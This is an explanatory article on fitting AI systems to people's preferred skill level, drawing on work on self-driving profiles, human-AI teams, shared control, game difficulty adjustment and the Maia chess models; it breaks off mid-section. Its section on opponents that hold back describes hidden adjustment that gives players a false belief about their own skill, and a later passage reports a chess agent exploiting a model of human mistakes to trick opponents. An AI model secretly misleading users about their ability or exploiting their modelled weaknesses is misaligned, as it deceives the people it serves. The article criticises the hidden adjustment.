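# Fitting AI systems to the skill level people prefer: the case for human choice over maximal performance

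## What it means to tune an AI system's skill to a person

Developers mostly judge an AI system by its task performance, meaning how well it does on the task's own measure, such as a game score, a lap time or the share of diagnoses it gets right. That is reasonable for a system that works alone, but many systems play against people, drive them, teach them or share a job with them. Some researchers in AI and human-computer interaction argue that these systems should run at the level of skill and help each person prefers, even when that is well below what the system can do.

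Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. Its manual page lists five speed profiles. In Sloth, the default, the car stays under the speed limit. In Standard, it matches the flow of traffic. In Mad Max, the most aggressive profile, it drives fastest and changes lanes often. Someone who tries Mad Max and goes back to Sloth has chosen the lowest task performance available, at least as measured by journey time. The claim at issue is that this need not be a mistake, because the best setting for a person may not be the one with the highest task performance.

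Some apparent preferences for low performance are really preferences for something the measure left out. Journey time, for example, is a poor measure of driving, and a measure that also counted collisions or frightened passengers might rank Sloth first. The harder cases are when the measure is fair and the person still wants something else, or when the person's own part in the task changes which system works best.

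### What a person can set

Tuning can change four things: the system's strength, its style, its share of control and the amount of help it gives. Strength is how well the system does the task when it acts. A chess program that looks fewer moves ahead, for example, is weaker. Style is how the system acts at a given strength. Two cars can arrive in the same minute, one by staying in the slow lane and the other by changing lanes a dozen times. Share of control matters when the person and the system act at the same time, as when both turn the steering wheel. Amount of help is how much the system offers and when. A tutoring program might give a hint, the next step or the whole solution.

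Products often control several behaviors with one setting. Tesla's profiles change speed and lane-changing habits together. An earlier version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* let the driver choose Chill, Standard or Hurry as a driving style and separately set a "Max Speed Offset", a percentage above the detected speed limit. A driver who wanted few lane changes at a brisk pace could choose that combination. With a single control, the driver has to pick the profile closest to what they want.

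The phrase "human in the loop", often used in writing about these systems, covers at least three jobs. A person may set the system's level, share the task with it, or check its output and step in when it goes wrong. The literature review *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider range, from people who only supply data and feedback to people who help design the system, and places most existing work near the data and feedback end.

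A Tesla driver has two of the three jobs, since the driver picks the profile and must supervise the car at every moment. According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*, a news report from August 2026, Tesla removed the maximum-speed setting in 2025, but drivers remain liable for any speeding tickets. Drivers therefore have less choice over how the car drives but must still do all of the supervising. One owner replied that Tesla should pay the tickets in that case.

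### Three goals that can pick three different systems

Write *a* for an AI system and *h* for a particular person. Three quantities then matter:

- T(*a*) is the task performance of *a* alone.
- J(*a*, *h*) is team performance: how well the task goes when *a* and *h* do it together.
- U<sub>h</sub>(*a*) is the value that *h* puts on *a*. If U<sub>h</sub>(*a*) is greater than U<sub>h</sub>(*b*), then *h* would rather have *a* than *b*.

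Only T leaves the person out, so only T is sure to have the same winner for everybody.

T and J can conflict. Suppose that a doctor reads 100 scans with an AI adviser. System A gets 10 wrong, with no pattern to the errors, so the doctor cannot tell when to doubt it, accepts every answer, and ends up with 90 right. System B gets 15 wrong, but those 15 are exactly the blurred scans, so the doctor reads the blurred ones unaided and gets 12 of them right, which brings the team's total to 97. The team does better with the less accurate system because its errors are predictable. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) makes this argument for an overseer who either accepts the AI system's recommendation or solves the problem alone. In its experiments on real datasets, training a model for expected team results, given assumptions about human skill and the harm mistakes cause, could beat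 training it for accuracy.

J and U<sub>h</sub> can also diverge. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and an AI partner chase moving targets on a screen for a joint score. One of their five agents, called Ignorant, ignored the person and maximised its own points. The other four followed extra rules meant to make them considerate, such as avoiding targets the person was already chasing.

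With up to 15 targets on the screen, a different agent did best on each measure. The agent called Ignorant scored the most points itself. Omit had the highest team score, though its lead over Ignorant was not statistically significant. People liked Divide best, choosing it in 68% of its pairings, against 23% for Ignorant. With at most five targets, Ignorant had both the highest individual score and the highest team score, yet people chose it only 20% of the time.

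This is good evidence that people do not simply pick the partner that wins, but it does not fit the notation exactly. The agents earned their points in joint play, where every target the agent takes is one the person cannot have, so those points only roughly approximate T. Each participant also compared only two of the five agents, so the 68% describes the group and does not give any individual's full ranking. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found a similar gap among 241 participants playing the cooperative card game Hanabi. The team's final score only weakly predicted which AI partners people liked. Hanabi players can communicate only through a few permitted hints, so one might have expected the score to matter more than usual.

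A single session also doesn't show how the system affects the person over time. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh et al., 2025) describes skill atrophy, the gradual loss of skill through over-reliance, as a significant concern with assistive systems. A fourth consideration is therefore what *h* can still do without *a* after months of using it. An assistant could rank first on T, J and U<sub>h</sub> and still leave its user unable to do the task when it breaks down.

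### What counts as a preference

There are several ways to determine U<sub>h</sub>, and they may give different values. We could use a person's stated preference (what they say they want), their revealed preference (what their choices show they want), or their informed preference (what they would want if they knew the consequences).

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that participants tended to prefer a car that drove much more defensively than they did, and that they believed this defensive style was their own. If a carmaker asked such people what they wanted, they might well say "a car that drives like me". If it then copied their actual driving, it would build a car too aggressive for them. The carmaker needs to know how people want to be driven, which their own driving may not show.

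Tesla is trying to infer drivers' preferences from their behaviour. When owners asked for the maximum-speed control back, the company's AI lead, Ashok Elluswamy, called it "an anti pattern", programmers' slang for a common but harmful design, and said that Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead, as Teslarati reported. But behaviour can be hard to interpret. An owner in Australia replied that the main reason for taking over was that the car had the speed zone wrong. Software that treated those takeovers as a preference for a different speed would be mistaking its own errors for the driver's taste. Similarly, a driver who leaves the car in Sloth may prefer it or may never have opened the menu. Raees and colleagues would not count this kind of inference as active participation, because their review required an interaction to be explicit, intentional and informed,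 and guessing a user's interests from their activity does not meet that requirement.

Informed preference is the most attractive of the three and the hardest to observe. A learner who enjoys heavy steering assistance might ask for less after hearing that it slows learning, but until someone explains this and asks again, we can only guess. Appeals to informed preference are also open to abuse, since a company can always claim that its customers would agree with it if they knew more. And people come to want what they are used to, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences.

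To turn choices into numbers, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It relates the difference in value between two options, X and Y, to the probability that a person picks one over the other:

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = U(X) − U(Y)

Here log is the natural logarithm. If U(X) is 0.7 higher than U(Y), then P(X)/P(Y) is e<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 2, so the person picks X about 67% of the time. A difference of zero gives even odds. Mayer and colleagues built their analysis on this formula. They wrote each agent's value as a weighted sum of features, such as the gap between the human's score and the agent's, and estimated each feature's weight from people's choices.

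The model has two limits that matter when fitting a system to one person. Because every option gets a single number, the formula cannot represent someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More seriously, when a researcher pools many people's choices and 67% favor X over Y, the figure could mean that each person picks X two times in three, or that two thirds of people always want X and the rest always want Y. Giving everyone X would suit the first group fairly well, but the second group needs a setting that lets each person choose between X and Y.

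### Sharing control by formula

Share of control has a standard formula of its own. Roboticists use the term shared control for an arrangement that combines a person's commands and the machine's into one action. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, analysed such assistance as a blend of two policies, a policy being a rule that gives an action for each situation. The simplest blend is a weighted average:

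action = α × expert policy + (1 − α) × person's policy

The weight α, or assistance level, is the machine's share of control. At 0 the person acts alone, and at 1 the machine does. Srivastava and colleagues, who taught novices to drive a racing circuit in a simulator, set α separately for each control. In one mode, α was 0.8 for steering and braking and 0 for the throttle, which the student controlled alone. If the machine's steering input was 10 degrees left and the student's was 20, the car would turn left by 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 degrees.

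Readers who go to the original papers may need to check whether α is the operator's share of control or the system's. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses α for the operator's share and fixes it at 0.5.

*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out that averaging two actions may produce one that is worse than either. Suppose the driver steers left of a post and the machine steers right of it. Either plan works, but the average hits the post. Partly for such reasons, blending is one technique among many. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, counted 32 papers that blend inputs among 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024.

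The formula also doesn't specify who chooses α. Some authors reserve "shared control" for systems whose level the person tunes by hand and use "shared autonomy" for those that adjust themselves, although Hagenow and colleagues treat the terms as interchangeable because practice overlaps so much. The robot-training system *BlenDAgger* (2026) adjusts itself, recomputing the split from moment to moment. It gives the human operator more control when the operator's action differs from the machine's, when the machine's policy is uncertain, or when the operator pushes hard on the controls. The operator can therefore take over quickly but isn't asked how much help they would like. Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggested that a good split depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and also on the particular user, so a rule with no individual setting leaves out differences between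 users.

### Human-centred AI

Judging systems by J and U<sub>h</sub> as well as T is part of a wider movement, human-centred AI, which developed where AI research and human-computer interaction overlap. Much of its vocabulary comes from a debate about automation. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, with the person having less control as the computer takes on more. The levels range from a computer that offers no assistance, through one that suggests a single course of action, to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

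Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the ladder had misled designers, and he put automation and human control on separate axes. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the shot, previews the result and can tap the screen to move the focus. His medical example is more relevant to preferred levels. Some patients recovering from surgery squeeze a trigger to release pain relief, and the device then locks, typically for six to ten minutes, to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman would add sensors and machine learning to fit the doses to the patient, who would still ask for the amount but would not set the limits.

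He does not recommend that every design be high on both axes. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and someone learning the piano wants to do the playing. He warns against excess in both directions, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control, and he leaves the loss of human skills as a difficult open question. His case rests more on well-chosen examples than on measurement. He calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, and without them it is hard to test whether a design is high on both.

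The human-centered AI movement has no agreed boundary either. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021), in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, complain that the term lacks a clear definition. They propose several conditions, including that people must always be able to intervene, which Shneiderman's airbag would not meet. They also exclude agents that compete with people, so their account doesn't cover a chess program that plays down to its opponent's level. Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates, while Mayer, Siu and their colleagues study them as teammates.

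These authors are all dissatisfied with benchmarks as the main yardstick. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and it ranks systems by T alone. Raees and colleagues observe that practice still relies heavily on such metrics. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) set out to match agents to preferred skill levels in *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, and noted how few others had tried. Strong systems are still worth building. Shneiderman's stated aim is to raise human performance, and a strong system that can run at a lower level will suit more people than a weak one. But a developer can't learn from a high score where in its range a particular person wants the system to run, or whether it works well at that level. A game opponent that loses by blundering at random is weaker, but most players would still find it a poor match.

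## Game agents trained to a difficulty that a person chooses

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. If the task is so hard that the agent almost never succeeds by luck, it has little to learn from. Researchers therefore often start with an easy version and raise the difficulty in stages, a sequence they call a curriculum.

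Zeng and colleagues put a person in charge of the training curriculum because they wanted an agent at the level a person prefers, whereas a curriculum usually aims to produce the strongest possible agent. Games were a convenient starting point because players make many decisions and lose interest when a game becomes too easy or their progress stalls. They also named driving systems, language-based assistants and robot companions as agents that should adjust to people's preferences and needs.

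*How Human Centered AI Will Contribute Towards Intelligent Gaming Systems* (Zeng, 2021) proposed learning about players from existing data such as replays, videos, social networks and questionnaires. The 2022 system needs far less data, relying on about ten explicit choices from someone watching the agent train.

### How the training works

The procedure is a short loop:

1. The person sets the difficulty of the task.
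2. The agent trains at that difficulty for a tenth of the total training steps.
3. The person looks at how the agent is doing, then makes the task easier, makes it harder or leaves it unchanged.
4. The loop repeats until training ends.

Zeng and colleagues tried this in three simulated environments.

| Environment | The agent's task | What the person adjusts | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | Reach a goal square without hitting an obstacle | Number of obstacles, up to 5 | 50,000 |
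| Wall-Jumper | Get past a wall and land on a mat, with a box available to climb on | Height of the wall, up to 8 | 5 million |
| SparseCrawler | Move a four-armed body to a target on the ground | Radius of the target, up to 40 (larger is harder) | 10 million |

Volunteers would have to wait a long time for ten million training steps. The researchers cut SparseCrawler training from ten hours to three by running many copies of the environment in parallel.

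Wall-Jumper shows why it might help to have a person set the difficulty. The agent earns 1 point for landing on the mat, loses 1 for falling off or running out of time, and loses 0.0005 for every step it takes. When the wall is low, the agent should jump straight over it. When the wall is high, it has to find the box first, which takes extra steps. An automatic curriculum that raised the wall at fixed intervals kept the agent on easy walls for its first 3 million steps, when going to the box only lowered its score. When the wall then became too high to jump, performance dropped sharply and the agent failed to adapt. Zeng and colleagues call this an "inertial" problem. A person who saw the agent stall could change the wall's height.

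Agents with a human guide generally did better than agents that trained on the full task from the start. In GridWorld, the unguided agent failed with more than three obstacles, while the guided agent handled all five. In SparseCrawler, the guided agent reached one or two more targets. In Wall-Jumper, one user's agent clearly beat the unguided agent, while another user's agent did about as well as the unguided one. Both users' agents did much better than the agent trained with an automatic curriculum.

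### What the experiments measured

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent's performance can adjust "in sync with the human desired difficulty level", but most of their evidence measures task performance, T. The main comparisons test each agent on the hardest version of its task and then across a range of difficulties, and a higher score always counts as better. To show that an agent had reached a desired level, the researchers could have asked each person to name a target beforehand and then measured how far the finished agent was from it. They don't report any such targets or any ratings of whether people liked the result.

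The word "difficulty" is also ambiguous. The person in this study sets how hard the task is for the agent, whereas a player cares about how hard the agent is to play against. An agent that has practised on high walls will often be stronger, but the automatic curriculum also ended on high walls and produced a poor agent. Users looked for the "neither too hard nor too easy" setting that helped the agent learn efficiently, and nobody played with or against any of these agents.

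Zeng and colleagues concede that they had few users but don't give the number. The contrast between the two Wall-Jumper users rests on one run each, so it could reflect luck in training as much as any difference between the people. The automatic curriculum was also a weak baseline, since it raised the wall on a fixed schedule regardless of how the agent was doing. A curriculum that waited for signs of progress might have closed much of the gap.

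The study does show that a few coarse choices by a person can steer a training run of millions of steps. This is useful for making agents of different strengths, but someone still has to find out which agent each player enjoys. In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained opponents for the fighting game Street Fighter II and had a language model choose among them for each player, using the player's results and feedback. They did ask players about enjoyment and got favourable answers, though again from a small group.

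### Flow and difficulty adjustment

The idea of a level between too hard and too easy comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who called a state of absorbed, effortful concentration "flow." In his theory, people are most likely to enter flow when an activity's challenge matches their skill. Too much challenge frustrates them, and too little bores them. A player's skill grows with practice, so the challenge has to grow as well.

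Game designers turned this into dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which software measures how a player is doing and changes the game to keep the challenge near a target. Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, described an early example. Their system, Hamlet, ran inside the engine of the shooting game Half-Life and looked for players who were about to run out of health. It treated the total damage a player would take over the coming moments as roughly normally distributed and calculated

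P(shortfall) = 1 − F(z)

where z is the player's current health and F(z) is the probability that the damage will be z or less. Suppose that a player has 45 points of health and that Hamlet expects 40 points of damage, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of a shortfall is then about 31%. If Hamlet leaves a health pack worth 15 points in the player's path, the chance falls to about 2%.

Even an automatic system like Hamlet needs someone to decide how much the player should struggle. Hunicke and Chapman designed two targets for it to use alongside its forecast. Under "Comfort Zone", players would stay at around 50% health. Under "Discomfort Zone", meant for more experienced players, they would spend most of their time fighting back from 15 or 20%.

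Hamlet changes supplies and enemies, while other systems change how well an opponent makes decisions, which is closer to what Zeng and colleagues had in mind. *Minibal* (2026) describes one family of such systems, AlphaDDA, which modifies the board-game program AlphaZero. AlphaDDA estimates who is winning and weakens or strengthens its play accordingly. One version does this by favoring worse moves.

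Most such systems judge the player by performance alone, which can be misleading. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) separates objective difficulty, the probability that a player fails, from subjective difficulty, which researchers can learn only by asking players. It notes that very few studies have examined how the two relate. Inferring what players want is harder still. In *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization*, Zhu and Ontañón (2020) describe a player who got lost in one area of the horror game Silent Hill: Shattered Memories. The game treated this as a preference for the area and supplied more of the same. Zeng's three buttons at least avoid that kind of mistake.

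### Whether matched difficulty makes games more enjoyable

Small studies often find that adjusting difficulty to the player improves the experience. In *Colwell's Castle Defence* (2018), adding difficulty adjustment raised weak players' average enjoyment from 5.8 to 8 out of 10, and strong players' from 5.9 to 8.3. *Adaptation in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2015) describes a more careful test with 42 people, who had to score 300 points in a shooting game before a 90-second timer ran out. For 22 of them, the timer secretly ran slower when they were doing badly and faster when they were doing well, so a session could last from 72 to 108 seconds. This group reported more immersion, averaging 121.1 on a standard questionnaire against 113.5 for the others.

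A larger controlled experiment found no such benefit. In *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed data from 311 people who played a board game against an AI opponent. A strong game program normally simulates many possible continuations and picks the move most likely to lead to a win, but this one picked the move most likely to lead to a chosen final margin. Depending on the group, the target was for the AI to lose by 15 points, draw or win by 15, in a game where a typical player scores about 30.

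| Opponent's aim | Player's median margin | Players who won | Mean enjoyment score | Chose to play again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose by 15 | +18 | 100% | 39.3 | 20% |
| Draw | −1 | 13% | 38.2 | 29% |
| Win by 15 | −15 | 6% | 37.5 | 30% |

The opponent came very close to its targets, but the groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in the share of people who played again. If matching difficulty to skill mattered as much as flow theory suggests, people who lost heavily should have enjoyed playing noticeably less than people in close games.

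These findings are not conclusive. The participants were paid and played only two full games after a short tutorial, so novelty may have kept them interested. The "balanced" group lost 63% of the time, though narrowly, and players who ask for a fair match may not mean a close defeat. And because the opponent adjusted to the player, people who got better at the game did not get better results.

In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) think this last point is the important one. They argue that people enjoy medium difficulty because they learn most there, and that an opponent that cancels out learning removes the fun. They cite the null result of Cutting and colleagues as support, which seems too strong. The experiment had no group whose results were allowed to improve, so it didn't test the learning explanation and leaves it open.

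Brändle and colleagues have better evidence of their own, from about 1.8 million player votes on levels of three games: the puzzle game Robozzle, the racing game Trackmania and the platform game Super Mario Maker. In all three, levels of medium difficulty were the most popular overall. The Super Mario Maker data are the most convincing because difficulty was measured by the share of attempting players who failed to finish a level, rather than by anyone's opinion. In those data, however, players liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones, and they preferred levels about as hard as the label had led them to expect.

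Two smaller experiments supported these extra factors. In one, 98 people guessed numbers from a series of machines and stayed longest with machines that were about as unpredictable as the earlier ones had led them to expect. In the other, 44 people uncovered tiles on grids and kept going longer when the tiles showed high numbers, even though the points were worth nothing. People seem to like success for its own sake, which is a reason to make an opponent somewhat weaker than the player.

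However, the votes are not enough to determine how to fit a game to one person. A level that half of all players fail is of medium difficulty overall, but it may be trivial for one voter and far too hard for another. Brändle and colleagues had little information about individual players, so they could not compare each voter's skill with the level's difficulty.

The most relevant result for a system whose user sets the level may come from an online educational game. In the first experiment of *Is difficulty overrated?*, with a sample of 10,472, some players got a random difficulty and others chose their own. According to Cutting and colleagues' summary, players with a random level played longer the easier it was, and medium difficulty did best only among those who had chosen their level. Choosing a challenge may make people more willing to put up with it, or people who choose a medium level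 may be keener players to begin with. If the second explanation is right, giving everyone else a medium level would not make them keener, so under either explanation offering the choice is safer than imposing a medium level.

More recent work has improved how well difficulty is matched to the person, but hasn't settled whether people enjoy the result more. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) describes a virtual-reality training task that adjusts its difficulty using eye movements and bodily signals. Participants' ratings clustered around "Just Right" far more than in an earlier study with fixed difficulty. However, this compares two separate studies, and rating a task's difficulty as "Just Right" doesn't show that someone enjoyed it.

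*Beyond Asking* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that players die less often on easier levels whether or not the software has modeled them accurately. It therefore compared levels built from a player profile with levels that were simply easier. With an accurate profile, four of five simulated players survived, compared with three on the simply easier levels and two at uniform difficulty. The weakest simulated player died every time because the generator could not make a level easy enough. Each combination ran only once, and the test could not measure enjoyment because the players were simulated.

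Difficulty probably matters to enjoyment, but less than designers tend to assume, and there is no sign that one win-loss ratio suits everybody. Cutting and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis also found only a small relation between balance and motivation, even though every study it covered relied on players' own judgements of difficulty and skill. These findings weaken the case for automatic matching more than the case for letting people choose.

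### The honesty of an opponent that holds back

Every player in Cutting and colleagues' easy group won, typically by 18 points. The opponent was playing to lose heavily and would have done much the same against a better or worse player, though someone who won could reasonably have mistaken the result for a sign of talent. People in this group felt no less in control of the outcome than the others did.

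The main objection to hidden adjustment is that it gives players a false belief about their own ability. Denisova and Cairns's slow timer had a similar effect. Players who needed up to 108 seconds to reach the goal believed they had done it in 90. *Assistance in Games*, a student dissertation (Lusty, 2026), compared three versions of a platform game and reported that invisible help improved players' view of their own skill. Lusty presents this as a benefit, and it may be one for an evening's entertainment, but it harms players who go on to enter a tournament or stop practising.

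Commercial designers have often assumed that difficulty adjustments should be hidden from players. Destructoid's *Good Idea, Bad Idea* describes how the shooting game Max Payne adjusted aiming help and enemy health without telling players, and treats their failure to notice as proof that it worked.

One reply is that players consent, but this applies only to people who know that the difficulty is being adjusted. A parent who goes easy on a child at draughts is hardly a fraud, and an adult who picks "easy" from a menu knows that the opponent will hold back. But someone who buys a game without knowing that it adjusts has not agreed to be allowed to win.

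Developers could tell players that a game adapts to them, and the evidence suggests that this wouldn't spoil the game. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) told players that a game contained an adaptive AI when it did not, and the players felt more immersed. A follow-up, *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2019), used two games and varied separately whether the game adapted and what players were told about it. Players who were told that the game would adapt to them were more immersed whether or not it did, and the effect lasted through longer sessions. Because a false disclosure seems to work as well as a true one, players' enjoyment is poor evidence that a product actually adapts.

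People in these experiments were informed before they played, so the results don't show how someone would react to discovering, after weeks of winning, that the opponent had been letting them win. In the timer study, players learned the truth only after filling in the immersion questionnaire, so their scores can't reflect their reaction to it. Denisova and Cairns suggested that people who noticed the adjustment over repeated play might feel "short changed", and pointed to Mario Kart, where experienced players can resent the help others receive. *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game* adds that outside adjustment confuses some players, who misjudge whether they or the game caused a result.

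A visible setting avoids most of this. In Zeng's system the person moves the slider and watches the agent's progress, so there is no secret to discover. But *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) points out that frequent changes to the difficulty can break a player's immersion. A reasonable compromise would be to let players choose a policy once, such as Hamlet's Comfort Zone or Discomfort Zone, and leave the small adjustments to the software. After the match, the game could show how strongly the opponent had played, so that players could still learn something about their own skill from a win. Chess has a simpler solution, because an engine that imitates players of a stated rating can be weak without steering the result.

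## Chess engines built to partner weaker players

Even if people cared only about winning, the strongest player would not always make the best partner. Suppose a strong engine and a weaker player take turns moving for the same side, and each position has a value from 0 to 100, with higher values better for the team. The engine has to choose between a brilliant move that is hard to follow up and a plain one that is easy to follow up.

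| Engine's move | Value if the partner follows up correctly | Value if not | Chance of a correct follow-up | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 90 | 40 | 30% | 55 |
| Plain | 75 | 60 | 90% | 73.5 |

The expected value of the brilliant move is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55, and that of the plain move is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 = 73.5. The engine should therefore choose the plain move with this partner, although it should choose the brilliant move when playing alone, because it can find the follow-up itself and 90 is more than 75. The brilliant move would be the better choice with a partner who found the difficult follow-up more than about two thirds of the time.

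In the earlier notation, the brilliant move is better for task performance, T, and the plain move is better for team performance, J. Both players want to win, so the difference is not a matter of taste. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, similarly complained that engines like Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, recommend the moves they would play themselves, which are not always the moves an average player should play.

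To do this calculation, an engine needs figures like the 30% and the 90%. It needs a model of how weaker players actually move.

### How Maia imitates players of a given rating

The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether this makes an engine play like a weaker person. They took positions from human games on the website Lichess and checked how often 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different search limit, picked the move the person had played.

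The versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human players' moves. All of them matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, even though some versions were much weaker than others. A rating summarises a player's results, and the average on Lichess was about 1525. A weakened Stockfish makes different mistakes from the ones weak players make. Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of moves, but no version was much better at predicting one level of player than another.

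Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but its makers trained it on human games to predict the player's next move, whether or not it was good. They trained nine versions for rating bands from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players in the same band. Maia does not search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse. The nine versions correctly predicted roughly 46% to 53% of human moves, and each was most accurate for players near its own band.

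*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with one model that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of players' moves on a common test set, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original. No model could get close to 100% because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, a player won't always make the same move in the same position.

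The Maia models' training data leave out everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds on the clock, a gap that matters for an engine meant to partner people. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two models with Maia-3's design on data that included time scrambles, and gave only one of them the clock time. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. An engine that relied on the model without the clock would underestimate how often a hurried partner blunders and would play too many brilliant moves.

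### Teams of strong and weak engines

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, used Maia to build what they call skill-compatible agents, meaning strong agents whose actions a weaker partner can follow up well. Each of their teams has a strong "senior" and a weak "junior". The junior is normally the 1100 version of Maia, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile. They tried two team formats:

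- In the coin-flip format, a fair coin decides before each move whether the senior or the junior will make it, and the two cannot consult.
- In hand-and-brain chess, the senior is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the "hand" and chooses a move with a piece of that type.

People play hand-and-brain chess too. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has described picking objectively worse moves as the brain because they suited a weaker hand.

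The researchers built seniors in three ways. The tree-search agent adds search to Maia. It explores future positions assuming that everyone will play as Maia predicts, and it uses no strong engine.

The look-ahead agent's calculation is similar to the one in the worked example. In the coin-flip format, it looks at the next two moves after its own, one by the opponents and one by its own team. Either the senior or the junior could make each move, so there are four equally likely cases. The agent simulates all four and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning, using Leela to evaluate the resulting positions. In hand-and-brain chess, it averages over the moves that the hand might make with each type of piece.

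The retrained agent starts as Leela. The researchers generated 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia, then used those games to train Leela's network to play with a weak partner.

Each agent then joined a Maia junior against a team of Leela and an identical Maia junior. In the scores below, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so 50% is an even match. The last column shows how the agents did against Leela in ordinary chess, with no juniors.

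| Senior | Coin-flip format | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search on Maia | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% or 4.5%, depending on the format it trained for |
| Unmodified Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three designs beat Leela as partners but lost heavily to it as solo players. The last row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that a weaker senior does better just because it resembles its junior. Unmodified Maia resembled the junior most and did worst. In hand-and-brain chess, adding it as the brain was worse than letting the junior Maia choose its own moves, which scored 40% against the same opponents.

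### Helping partners and tricking opponents

To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the mover's chance of winning. In the coin-flip games, the look-ahead agent lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its junior lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior lost 4.21. The two juniors were the same program, so the difference came from the positions they had to play.

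A senior can produce such a gap by helping its own junior or by tricking the opposing one, and the look-ahead agent did both. The opposing junior lost 1.38 points more when it moved just after this agent than when it moved just after the agent's junior. The agent also reduced its own junior's losses, by 1.88 points when Leela made the move in between and by 0.61 when Leela's junior did.

The researchers also built a version of the look-ahead agent that only tricked opponents, which scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner, which scored 57%. The tree-search agent's success in hand-and-brain chess also seems to have come from tricking opponents. Its choice of piece made its hand's moves slightly worse on average, but the opponents made larger errors in reply.

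Outside games, 57% is a better guide than 66.5% to the value of a considerate partner, since a doctor reading scans with an AI system, for example, has no opponent to trick. The 57% result is still a clear win over Leela. The results also show that a model of someone's mistakes can be used to exploit them as well as help them.

### When the partner is not the expected one

The agents did less well with juniors they weren't designed for. In the coin-flip format, the tree-search agent built for a 1100-level junior fell to 41.5% when paired with the 1900 version of Maia, and the look-ahead agent fell to 53%. Agents built for the 1900 version still beat Leela when paired with the 1100 version. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents built for weak players take risks to set traps, which backfire when stronger players see through them.

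They also tried juniors that imitated 23 particular Lichess players. The look-ahead agent did not have models of these individuals, so it used the generic Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it scored significantly above 50% with 18 of the 23. With two other players, using a model of the individual instead of a generic one raised the score from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other.

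The agents failed with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as the 1100 version of Maia. Both the look-ahead agent and the retrained agent scored 44% with it. The agents therefore had to fit a partner's style as well as its strength.

### Tests with people

All these juniors were programs, and Maia is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Playing alongside a superhuman engine also takes it into positions that were rare in its training games. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked whether Maia still played like a person when teamed with Leela. Maia kept some human habits, such as favoring captures and checks. People also tend to avoid moving pieces backwards, but Maia avoided such moves no more than Leela did.

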